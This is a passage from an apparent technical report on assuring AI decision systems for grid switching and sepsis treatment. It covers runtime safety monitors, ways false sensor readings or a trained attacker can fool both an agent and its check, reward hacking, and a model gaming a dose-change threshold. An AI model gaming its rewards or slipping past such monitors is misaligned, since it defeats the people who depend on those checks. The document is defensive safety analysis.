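GridOptions therefore works at the advice level. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room and classes it as "AI-assisted full human control". Its developers also call it AI, but the first version uses only physics calculations and search methods, with no trained model. An assurance case for it can rely mostly on conventional software evidence,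 plus evidence of what operators do with the plans.

A search can still give poor advice. Groeneveld and colleagues compared two ways of planning for one very congested day. An exact method found plans that removed every N-1 overload in the simplified calculation, including one kind that needed only a single change of arrangement during the day. An evolutionary search, which improves a population of plans by recombining and altering them, found no plan that removed them all in 30 minutes. An operator who relied on that search might have paid for redispatch unnecessarily. The exact method took less than three minutes once the flows were available, so it can serve as a benchmark for learned agents on the same problem.

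A 2025 review for NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 grid operators had switching tools partly developed and in operation, mostly with a manual step. NESO also found that the tools were not connected to the operators' live control systems. Trained models do have a role in a related task, voltage control. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Japan's Nagano region that uses neural networks to recommend voltage settings, and reports that it kept voltages within range with fewer equipment operations.

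The agents under test in AI4REALNET, a European research project, are closer to switching by themselves. They use reinforcement learning and act directly on simulated grids in Grid2Op, an open-source program. In a real control room, they would at first recommend actions for an operator to accept or reject, though autonomous control is one of the project's research aims. In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation, Bessa said that the partners planned to combine their components that April at RTE, the French grid operator, and that the project runs until March 2027. Because the same agent can have full autonomy in the simulator and only an advisory role in the control room, a good simulator score is weak evidence of how well people will use its advice.

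### A case for an agent that switches by itself

Suppose a grid company wants to let an agent open and close couplers at nine substations without human approval for each change. The agent may make only one change at a time, choose only arrangements that engineers have approved, and have no more than three couplers open. These restrictions keep it at the limited-control level, whereas an agent that planned its own long switching sequences would have full autonomy.

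The top claim is that the agent's switching does not cause an overload or a loss of supply while the grid is inside the operating envelope. An approved arrangement that works at noon may be harmful at six in the evening, so the company has to claim that harmful switching is prevented, not that the grid can withstand any approved arrangement.

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switches only inside its operating envelope | Limits drawn up with control-room staff; a log of forced disconnections at each limit | Operators know a limit from experience that nobody wrote down |
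| No switch moves until a physics calculation shows that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule | Trials with actions known to be harmful; comparison of calculated and measured flows | The calculation omits an effect that matters, such as falling voltage |
| Missing, wrong or falsified readings do not lead to a harmful action | Tests with random faults and with an attacker trained against this agent | The agent and the physics check use the same false reading |
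| An operator can take over in time | Unannounced simulator drills that start from arrangements the agent chose | The operator inherits an unfamiliar grid in an emergency |
| Operators can make the grid secure again without the AI | A rehearsed way back from each arrangement; enough redispatch in reserve | The normal arrangement is itself overloaded |

The company also has to show that it needs the agent. For planning the next day, the exact method is fast, and its developers can prove that it finds the best plans within its model. The argument for a trained agent is its speed during the day. Bessa notes that conventional tools can be too slow for real-time switching. The fair comparison is probably between the agent and an operator who picks from a shortlist the exact method prepared the evening before.

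### The envelope and the physics check

Load and weather are the obvious limits for the envelope, but operators also work under others. De Oliveira and colleagues report that many promising academic switching tools fail in practice because they ignore such constraints. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) interviewed European grid operators to collect these constraints for *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. Their list includes voltage limits, whether a switch can operate, and coordination with neighbouring grids. A company could start from a list like this and ask its own staff what is missing. It might decide, for instance, that the agent must be off whenever a line in the region is out for repair.

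The envelope will also go out of date. Developers want to connect many new solar parks in the region that GridOptions covers, and operators there already see unfamiliar flows. If the company bases the limits on last year's flows, ordinary sunny days may soon fall outside them. Staff will then want to widen the envelope, but they need to run new tests first.

The physics check is a monitor that checks each action before it is carried out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op. A simulation predicts the load on every line one step after each proposed action. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the software blocks the action and does nothing instead. On a small grid with a forced line failure, an ordinary agent kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200. With the check,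 the same kind of agent lasted 158 steps, and a redesigned agent lasted all 200.

The evidence is thin because Malik's paper is a draft with placeholders for its figures and the test covered 20 runs. On a larger grid, the ordinary agent also completed all 200 steps without any check, and its peak load was almost the same as the full system's. The middle result is still instructive because the average peak load was 114 per cent of the limit even though the check intervened about 24 times per run. Blocking an action leaves the grid as it is, which does not help if a line is already overloaded. Doing nothing may be safe for a valve, but someone may have to act when a grid is stressed.

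Malik's check also covers only the grid with its present lines in service, so an action that breaks the N-1 rule could pass. A proper check repeats the flow calculation for the failure of each line. If the region has 200 lines and each calculation takes 0.05 seconds, checking one action takes 10 seconds, which is acceptable, but comparing 1,000 possible actions takes nearly three hours.

One response is to let a trained model narrow the choice first. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes an agent that uses a neural network to predict each action's overload risk and considers only a small set of candidates. This is easy to defend if the full calculation still comes last. A bad prediction may then exclude the best action, but the calculation would still reject a harmful one. If the company let the prediction replace the calculation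 to save time, the monitor would be as hard to justify as the agent.

The final calculation also has to use a suitable model of the grid. Planning tools commonly use the "DC approximation", which ignores losses in the lines and assumes that voltage is the same everywhere. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a plan without overloads in this approximation may still have problems with voltage, with stability just after a disturbance, or with the equipment that disconnects faulty lines. GridOptions deals with part of this by running the full "AC" calculation on its final plans. An autonomous agent would need that calculation for each action, and engineers would have to study the stability of every approved arrangement beforehand. They should also calculate what happens if a coupler jams, since switching wears the equipment and the check otherwise assumes that each command succeeds.

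### False readings and the 2025 robustness study

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which can include safety components in electricity supply, to be robust, but it does not specify how to measure robustness. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) proposed measurements for agents that manage grid congestion. They define robustness as maintaining performance when something disturbs the inputs, and resilience as adapting and recovering afterwards.

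Their robustness measures compare the same agent with and without false readings. They include how much reward (a score for running the grid well) the agent loses, how often its decision changes, how similar the new decision is to the old one, and how long the grid runs before it fails. They also include reward per action, which reveals an agent that keeps the power on only by switching far more often. The resilience measures are how far performance falls, how long the decline lasts and how long recovery takes.

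Tjhay and colleagues altered only the data the agent received, not the simulated grid itself. They used three kinds of disturbance on a simple 14-junction grid. Each result is an average over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days at five minutes a step.

| Disturbance | How it works | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Readings go missing or are wrong, for about half an hour on average | 6 to 34, depending on how often new faults start | Above 90% in most cases |
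| Small crafted errors | At every step, changes of up to 10% make the agent's best action look worse | Fewer than 2 | Above 90% |
| Trained attacker | A second AI learns when to interfere and which readings to change | 53 | Below 30% |

How often the agent's decisions changed was a poor measure of danger. At the highest rate of random faults, the agent changed 34 decisions per 1,000 steps and its performance fell relatively little. The trained attacker changed 53, and the grid survived for less than a third of its normal time, presumably because the attacker had learned which moments mattered. A company that tested only with random faults could truthfully report good robustness for an agent that a skilled attacker could defeat.

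The resilience results are harder to use. Under the trained attacker, a typical decline in reward lasted 424 steps and the recovery 518, about the same as under random faults, so these figures alone do not show how early the grid was failing. The recovery time is also long, at about 43 hours, but it measures how long the agent took to return to its best score, not how long any line was in danger.

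The 10 per cent limit on the crafted errors comes from an earlier study, which found that the software operators use to cross-check their readings misses changes up to that size. But the trained attacker could also replace a few readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. Tjhay and colleagues do not separate the damage done by each method, so their results may overstate what an attacker could do undetected. They also leave pass marks for certification to future work. Their study is therefore most useful as a test method, which a company would have to repeat on its own grid with the physics check in place.

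That check helps only if it has better data than the agent. Suppose a line rated at 100 megawatts carries 95, and an attacker lowers the reading by 10 per cent to 85.5. The agent proposes a switch that adds 8 megawatts. The check predicts 93.5 and approves the switch, but the line actually carries 103. If the check allowed for readings being 10 per cent too low, it would treat the 85.5 as 95 and block the switch. But that margin uses up roughly a tenth of the line's capacity, and GridOptions' whole benefit was a reduction of 10 to 20 per cent. Separate sensors for the most vulnerable lines might cost less than giving up that capacity. Tjhay and colleagues' method identifies the vulnerable readings, which on their grid were those for power lines and for the load at one substation.

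### Taking over, and getting back to a secure grid

An operator who has to take over from the agent has little time. Suppose a line can stay overloaded for 15 minutes before protective equipment disconnects it. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice the problem and switch off the agent, 10 to understand the arrangement it has left behind, and 4 to correct it. That takes 17 minutes, so the line is disconnected before the operator finishes. If the agent may use only arrangements that the operators have practised, they might understand the situation in 4 minutes and finish in 11. TenneT chose a fixed shortlist partly for a similar reason, and that reason would matter more for an agent that acts by itself.

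Control-room conditions make it harder for operators to respond when an AI agent fails. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, describes operators who work with narrower safety margins and collect information from many separate tools. AI4REALNET is developing an alarm that predicts when an agent is about to fail, which could give operators more time to act. Its developers would need to measure how many failures the alarm misses and how many minutes of warning it gives before the others.

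The fifth claim, recovery without the AI, may not hold if operators simply return the grid to its normal arrangement, with all couplers closed. On the day Groeneveld and colleagues studied, the worst N-1 load in that arrangement was at or above 100 per cent in every hour and reached 144 per cent in one. All the plans without overloads avoided the normal arrangement for the entire day. A grid that depends on the agent's switching cannot safely return to the normal arrangement, at least not without redispatch.

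The company should therefore require the software to confirm, before each switching action, that operators could reach a secure arrangement using conventional tools and the power stations available at that hour. If they could not, the software would refuse the action. The operators' route to that arrangement also has to avoid switches they cannot work remotely, which the GridOptions display marks for this reason. The evidence would be exercises in which staff disconnect the agent on a difficult simulated day and secure the grid by themselves.

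### Thirty thousand trials

All this evidence concerns the parts of the system. A regulator may also ask how often the whole thing goes wrong. Suppose the company wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions are harmful. As with the inspection robot, it needs enough independent trials without a failure, here to bring 0.9999ⁿ down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

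Showing with 95% confidence that an agent acts harmfully in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials requires about 30,000 independent trials without a harmful action. This number is about 3 divided by the target rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. A single harmful action during the trials raises it to about 47,000, and the trials have to start again if the agent is retrained.

An agent that switches ten times a day would need more than eight years to complete 30,000 actions on the real grid. Even at the target rate of 1 in 10,000, it would make a harmful switch about once every three years, which may be too often if one could black out a city.

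Two papers from 1993 showed that testing can do little to demonstrate that a system meets a much stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing for the failure rates required of aircraft software would take impossibly long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. By that reasoning, after 30,000 harmless actions, the chance that the next 30,000 will all be harmless is roughly even.

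The physics check can considerably reduce the number of trials needed. If the agent proposes a harmful action less than once in 100 times, and the check misses fewer than 1 in 100 harmful proposals, then harmful actions get past the check less than once in 10,000 times. Showing each of the first two rates with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the company can then be at least 90 per cent confident in both. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the check is no worse at catching the agent's real mistakes than at catching the harmful actions in its test. This may not hold if a false reading misleads both the agent and the check, so many of the 300 harmful proposals used to test the check should come from tests with bad data.

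### Why simulated trials count for less

A simulator can run 30,000 trials quickly, but they are seldom independent. Tjhay and colleagues' 35 runs contained up to 282,240 steps, which sounds like ample evidence. But each step begins where the previous one ended, with nearly the same flows and weather. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering:

effective number = total ÷ [1 + (steps per run − 1) × r]

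Here r is the correlation between outcomes in the same run. If r is only 0.01, the 282,240 steps are equivalent to about 3,500 independent steps, and if r is 0.1, to about 350. Steps in which the agent does nothing should not count as trials of its switching. If the company counts whole runs instead, even 35 runs without a failure would support only a claim that fewer than about 8 per cent of runs end in failure.

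Trials may also include too few hours when the grid is highly stressed. If 1 per cent of hours are highly stressed, 30,000 randomly chosen trials include about 300 from those hours. A perfect record in those 300 shows only that the failure rate under stress is below about 1 in 100. The overall claim of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be true even if the agent is unreliable in stressed hours, when the grid depends on it. The company should make a separate claim for those hours and concentrate its trials there.

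Running more trials does not make a simulator more realistic. A simulator contains only the failures that someone programmed into it, and an agent trained in it may learn tricks that work only because the simulator is simplified. Groeneveld and colleagues, for example, assumed perfect forecasts of supply and demand. If engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong about something important, no number of simulated trials can make them more than about 95 per cent confident in the results.

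Engineers can test the simulator by replaying recorded days and comparing the calculated flows with the measured ones. Viebahn and colleagues suggest re-evaluating plans against real-time data because the forecasts are usually flawed. The agent can then run in the control room without authority to act, so that engineers can compare its choices with the operators' and check both with the full N-1 calculation. This evidence is realistic but slow to collect, and it cannot show how the grid would have responded to switching actions that nobody carried out.

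Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose a similar order in a paper for CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers. Their three stages are written requirements, development away from the live grid and supervised operation on it, with criteria for whether to proceed from each stage to the next. Their example is an AI that sets protective equipment, but the method also suits a switching agent well, because the company must say what would make it stop the project before it has invested in the result. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that GridOptions is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries more advanced modes, and in 2025 they noted that its reliability and robustness had not yet been measured.

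Testing has to continue after the agent goes live. DNV's *Digital trust key to scaling artificial intelligence safely in energy networks*, an announcement from May 2026, argues that energy networks need assurance and monitoring in live operation as well as in testing, and that using more AI without this creates new risks. DNV sells assurance and certification to energy companies, so it would profit if they agreed. But VSL, the Dutch measurement institute, concluded from its own research that checking the software once is not enough for AI on the grid.

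### When many operators share one agent

The case so far covers one company, but in *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky examine what happens when critical infrastructure as a whole depends on AI from a handful of suppliers. In their December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, they cite several large cloud outages as evidence that this concentration is dangerous. They also say that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. For switching, that claim goes further than what NESO found in 2025, so operators can still deal with the concentration of suppliers before they depend on the agents.

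Suppose ten neighbouring operators buy the same agent. Their combined experience is useful because it reaches 30,000 actions in less than a year. But if the agent handles a certain weather pattern badly, and that weather covers the whole region, all ten operators' agents may make the same mistake within minutes. The N-1 rule protects a grid against the loss of one element, and several simultaneous wrong actions can easily disable more than one.

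Harm is possible even if every agent works as intended. Suppose a line between two grids has 100 megawatts to spare. To relieve its own lines, the agent on each side moves 70 megawatts onto the shared one. Each agent's physics check passes, since 70 is less than 100, but the line receives 140. Neither company could find this fault by testing its own agent alone. They would need joint simulations, and a rule that an agent must reserve capacity on a shared line before using it. The reservation system then becomes part of both assurance cases. Coordination between grids is already difficult. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a study of two major incidents in the Western Balkans, in 2023 and 2024, which found weaknesses in regional coordination.

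If the supplier updates the software of all ten agents on the same night, a new fault reaches every grid at once. The operators could agree that one of them installs each update first and runs it for several weeks, including some days when its grid is under stress, before the others install it. They could also use agents from different suppliers, though two agents trained in the same simulator may share that simulator's errors.

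Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity. An agent in a distant data centre might lose power or communications in the blackout that operators want it to prevent. The company should therefore run the agent and the physics check on its own premises with backup power, and test them with outside connections cut.

The same paper predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to step in. If one control room gets out of practice, experienced staff in a neighbouring one may be able to help, but if all ten control rooms have used the agent for years, they may all have lost the skill. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks to design against. Each grid operator could switch its agent off for a few days every month, on a rota so that most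 agents stay on. The first days should be quiet ones, but staff eventually need to manage a congested evening by hand, in a simulator if mistakes on the real grid would be too dangerous. If they can no longer do it, the claim that staff can take over is false, and the agent should lose its authority to reconfigure the grid until they can.

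## The AI Clinician: treatment advice for patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection in which the body's response damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the vessels and raise the blood pressure. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much can also do harm. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors can't calculate a dose's effect in advance the way a grid company can calculate what a switch will do.

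In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends these doses. The model is old and small by current standards, but doctors and safety engineers examined it together and published figures. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, called it a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stood. A registry entry, Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a plan to test it at two NHS trusts, first in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty, and then with the advice shown to them. Another entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study with 64 participants in which senior doctors judge the advice in real time. These studies prepare for a clinical trial and do not test whether more patients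 survive. In 2025, members of the same group described such systems as not yet deployed in clinical practice.

### Learning from old treatment decisions

The AI Clinician learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each decision point, the records show the patient's condition, the doses the doctors gave and what happened next. The model chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It receives a positive reward if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and a negative reward otherwise.

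That reward arrives long after most of the doses, so the model has to work out which doses contributed to it. The 2022 version does this by Q-learning. It keeps a score for every dose in every condition, and repeatedly moves each score towards:

immediate reward + γ × (best score in the patient's next condition)

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Over many repetitions, the value of a good outcome at the end of a patient's stay passes back to the decisions that led to it. The model then recommends the dose with the highest score.

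The grid agents also use reinforcement learning, but they test actions in a simulator. The AI Clinician can only compare decisions that doctors have already made.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for assuring machine learning. The method has six stages that run alongside development. Each stage has an argument template, which the developers fill in with their own evidence. The completed arguments together form the safety case for the machine-learning component. The last column of the table below applies each stage to the AI Clinician.

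| Stage | What the developers must show | Evidence it yields | For the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements fall to the model, given its role and who checks it | Descriptions of the setting, the system and the model; a list of requirements | The model should not advise severe under- or overdosing; a doctor makes the decision |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements keep their meaning when engineers restate them as something measurable | Performance and robustness requirements; expert review or simulation | "Treat very low blood pressure" becomes a minimum treatment below a stated pressure |
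| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Justified data requirements; a log of how the team produced the data; three separate data sets | Records of patients with sepsis, without those whose active treatment doctors had limited or withdrawn |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the training process suit the requirements | A development log; internal test results | The reward, and the reasons for choosing it |
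| 5. Verification | The model meets every requirement on data that its developers have not seen | Independent tests or mathematical proofs; a log of how the team kept the data apart | Counts of dangerous advice for new patients |
| 6. Deployment | The whole system is still safe with the model in it | Tests on realistic scenarios; a log of the model's errors | Doctors using the advice on a simulated ward |

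A team that finds a problem at one stage goes back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the model fails for a certain group of patients, for example, the team may need more data or a different requirement. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from developers, who otherwise tend to fix the particular examples in it without fixing the general weakness.

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) says that AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and adapts it. An agent that learns in a simulator produces its own data as it acts, so the adapted version replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning but learns from a fixed set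 of records, so the original questions about data still apply, including how far records from an American hospital represent patients, equipment and policies in a British one.

Imrie and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers would not want. They therefore want testers to check more than the reward and to concentrate on dangerous situations. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions. It met that target from random starting points, with 60.8 per cent, but missed it when it started near an obstacle, with 57.6 per cent.

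The method does not yet cover every kind of AI. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses primarily on traditional machine learning rather than large language models.

### Four dangerous decisions

Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They did not test the system in the field, and for data management they referred to the original 2018 paper. Because there is no agreed best dose, they identified doses that would clearly be wrong. The four hazards were too little or too much of either treatment. Expert doctors turned these into four scenarios that a computer could look for in 984,269 recorded decision points. Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury. Venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

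| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest dose of vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest dose of fluid | Blood pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

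The original AI Clinician chose the dangerous option less often than the doctors did in three of the scenarios. The difference was not statistically significant in the third row of the table, which has only 661 cases.

The researchers then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the four scenarios. They chose the figure of 30 by trial and error.

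| Who chose the doses | Dangerous decisions | Change from the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 21,489 (2.2%) | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% fewer |

Retraining lowered the model's estimated overall performance from 99.5 to 90 points, compared with about zero for the doctors. Some fall was inevitable because the new reward includes penalties that the old one did not. Festor and colleagues conclude that they made the model safer without substantially harming its performance.

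The improvement is small, since nearly 19,000 dangerous recommendations remain. A penalty lowers a dose's score without ruling the dose out. If the model scores "no treatment" at 70 points and "some treatment" at 35, subtracting 30 leaves 40 against 35, and the model still recommends no treatment. A few lines of conventional software could catch all the remaining cases, because the patient's readings and the proposed dose are enough to identify each scenario. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, the safety review had identified the lack of such hard rules as a hazard. A rule cannot determine the right dose, but it could withhold the advice and call a senior doctor. For an assurance case, such a rule would be much stronger evidence than a 12 per cent reduction in dangerous recommendations.

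These counts also come from the training records. They show that the new reward changed the model's behaviour on patients it was trained on, but stage 5 of AMLAS calls for data the developers have not seen.

The definitions of a dangerous decision may be too broad. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, which suggests either that intensive care is very careless or that the scenario includes patients who did not need treatment. Festor and colleagues found that doctors did this more often for patients who were less ill by other measures, and suggest that they may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. They also accept that some patients at the end of life probably remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. So "fewer dangerous decisions than doctors" means that the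 AI's decisions matched four rules less often, and some of the doctors' decisions that matched were probably good medicine.

### One hazard, from the ward to the training formula

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, examined a single hazard in more depth. They used a different reinforcement-learning model for the same two treatments, with records from the same database. They first drew the clinical workflow, in which the doctor chooses a dose, sees the AI's recommendation and makes a final decision, and a nurse gives the drug.

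Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then went through the workflow with prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They found six hazards in giving vasopressors and chose to examine one of them, a sudden change between one dose and the next. The body clears the usual vasopressor within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm.

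The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice too readily. Five concerned the design of the AI, and each of these became a requirement:

- The model's inputs must be sufficient for it to control sudden changes.
- The reward must reflect the desired clinical outcome.
- The training formula must penalise hazardous behaviour.
- The team must tune the model's settings on separate validation data.
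- The patients in the data must meet recognised criteria for sepsis.

Above these stood one overall requirement, that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice".

The first model failed this test badly. Jia and colleagues looked for patients with at least one large dose change, which they defined as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large change, out of 2,160 |
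|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The researchers made two modifications. They gave the model the relative change in dose as an extra input, and they added a term to the formula that training tries to minimise:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that, and λ sets its weight. These modifications removed more than three-quarters of the large changes. They build a concern from the bedside into the model's mathematics, and the team would not have found the fault by looking at predicted survival.

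It is less clear whether the model met the requirement. Jia and colleagues consider that it did, but 8 per cent is nearly three times the doctors' rate, and they had not said in advance how close the two rates had to be. The threshold also misses some jumps that are almost as big as those it counts. The model has five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the bottom level to the top is 0.786 and counts as large, but the new term does not penalise a jump of 0.746 from the second level to the top, and the test does not count it, although the difference would hardly matter to the patient. A model could therefore improve its result by giving a very small dose before every big increase. Nothing suggests that this one did, but counting the changes above 0.5 would show whether it had. The team also found the fault and measured the improvement on the same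 2,160 patients, so the modified model still needed a test on new ones.

The safety case is a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled". This claim splits into a branch for fluids, which the researchers left undeveloped, and a branch for vasopressors, which splits again by hazard. Of the hazards, the researchers developed only sudden changes, with a claim that the barriers against them are diverse and effective. Six barriers support this claim: the clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, and the model's evaluation, design, data preparation and interpretability (how far a doctor can see what the advice depends on).

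The case openly leaves some branches undeveloped, so any reader can see what is missing. Its claim that the safeguards are diverse is weaker. Evaluation, design and data preparation all happen before anyone uses the model, and the pump's alarm detects a blocked line but not an unwise dose. Interpretability helps only if the doctor uses it. Once the model has recommended a dangerous jump in dose, only the doctor and the nurse can stop it.

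### What past records cannot show

Both studies compare the AI's choices with the doctors'. Neither shows what would have happened to patients if they had received the AI's doses, because the records contain only each patient's outcome under the treatment they received.

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but the doctor at the bedside can see that 50 of them are very ill. The doctor gives those 50 a high dose, and 20 of them die. The other 50 get a low dose, and 5 die. Suppose also that 25 of the very ill patients would have died on the low dose. The records show 40 per cent mortality on the high dose and 10 per cent on the low dose, so the model learns to recommend the low dose. If doctors followed that advice for everybody, 30 of the 100 patients would die instead of 25. More records of the same kind would increase the model's statistical confidence in the wrong recommendation.

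Researchers can estimate how well a new policy would have done by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match it. This is one form of "off-policy evaluation", the general technique behind the scores of 99.5 and 90. The number of matching patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If the AI and the doctors agree on half of all decisions, independently each time, only one patient in 1,024 receives the AI's treatment throughout a course of ten decisions, or about 20 patients out of 20,000. The method also cannot correct for anything the doctor saw but nobody recorded. Festor and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and for this reason did not try to measure what happened to patients after "safe" and "unsafe" decisions.

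Past records can still show that a model recommends large jumps in dose or breaks a stated rule, because that depends on the model's output and not on the patient's response. Showing that patients do better with the AI requires a trial that compares patients whose doctors see its advice with patients whose doctors don't.

Averages over past patients can also hide a model's weaknesses. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients with sepsis. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors are most likely to want advice. An assurance case should therefore make a separate claim for complex cases, as the grid company's should for stressed hours.

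### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Festor's four scenarios test each dose by itself. A model could pass all four and still jump from no vasopressor to the maximum and back, which is the hazard Jia's team found. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli worked on both studies, so the difference came from the methods used to look for hazards, not from ignorance. Festor and colleagues also name hazards they left out, such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

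Every hand-written rule has this limitation, and the defeater "there is a hazard we have not thought of" never goes away completely. The prompts that Jia's team used make the search for hazards more systematic. In shadow mode, doctors could also review the cases in which the AI's dose differs most from the one the patient received, and check each for a new kind of danger. This would find hazards that no rule describes, but only those that occur during the review period.

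### Do doctors catch bad advice?

The remaining safeguard in both studies is the doctor. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and those for two of the six patients were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdosing. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

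The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The study's abstract gives a figure of 92 per cent, but this includes cases in which a doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Counting these cases is reasonable if a senior doctor is available. Junior doctors asked for help in 70 per cent of cases and senior ones in 28 per cent, so a hospital that relies on the 92 per cent figure has to show that someone will answer these requests, including overnight.

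The doctors would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 recommendations and 1.9 per cent are unsafe, the rate for the retrained AI Clinician. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop 158 of the 190 unsafe recommendations and let 32 through. They would also stop about 2,845 safe ones, so only one in 19 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

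The true number of unsafe recommendations that get past doctors could well be higher. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, and a doctor who sees one unsafe recommendation in fifty will probably be less alert. The participants had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The researchers acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made the unsafe advice easier to spot. The AI Clinician also learned from doctors, who left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the recorded cases. A doctor who would have made the same choice has no reason to object when the AI recommends it, so the doctor is not an independent barrier in those cases.

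Unsafe advice can do harm even when doctors don't fully accept it. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Colleagues can also influence whether doctors follow unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" followed a script to argue against the doctor's decision, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

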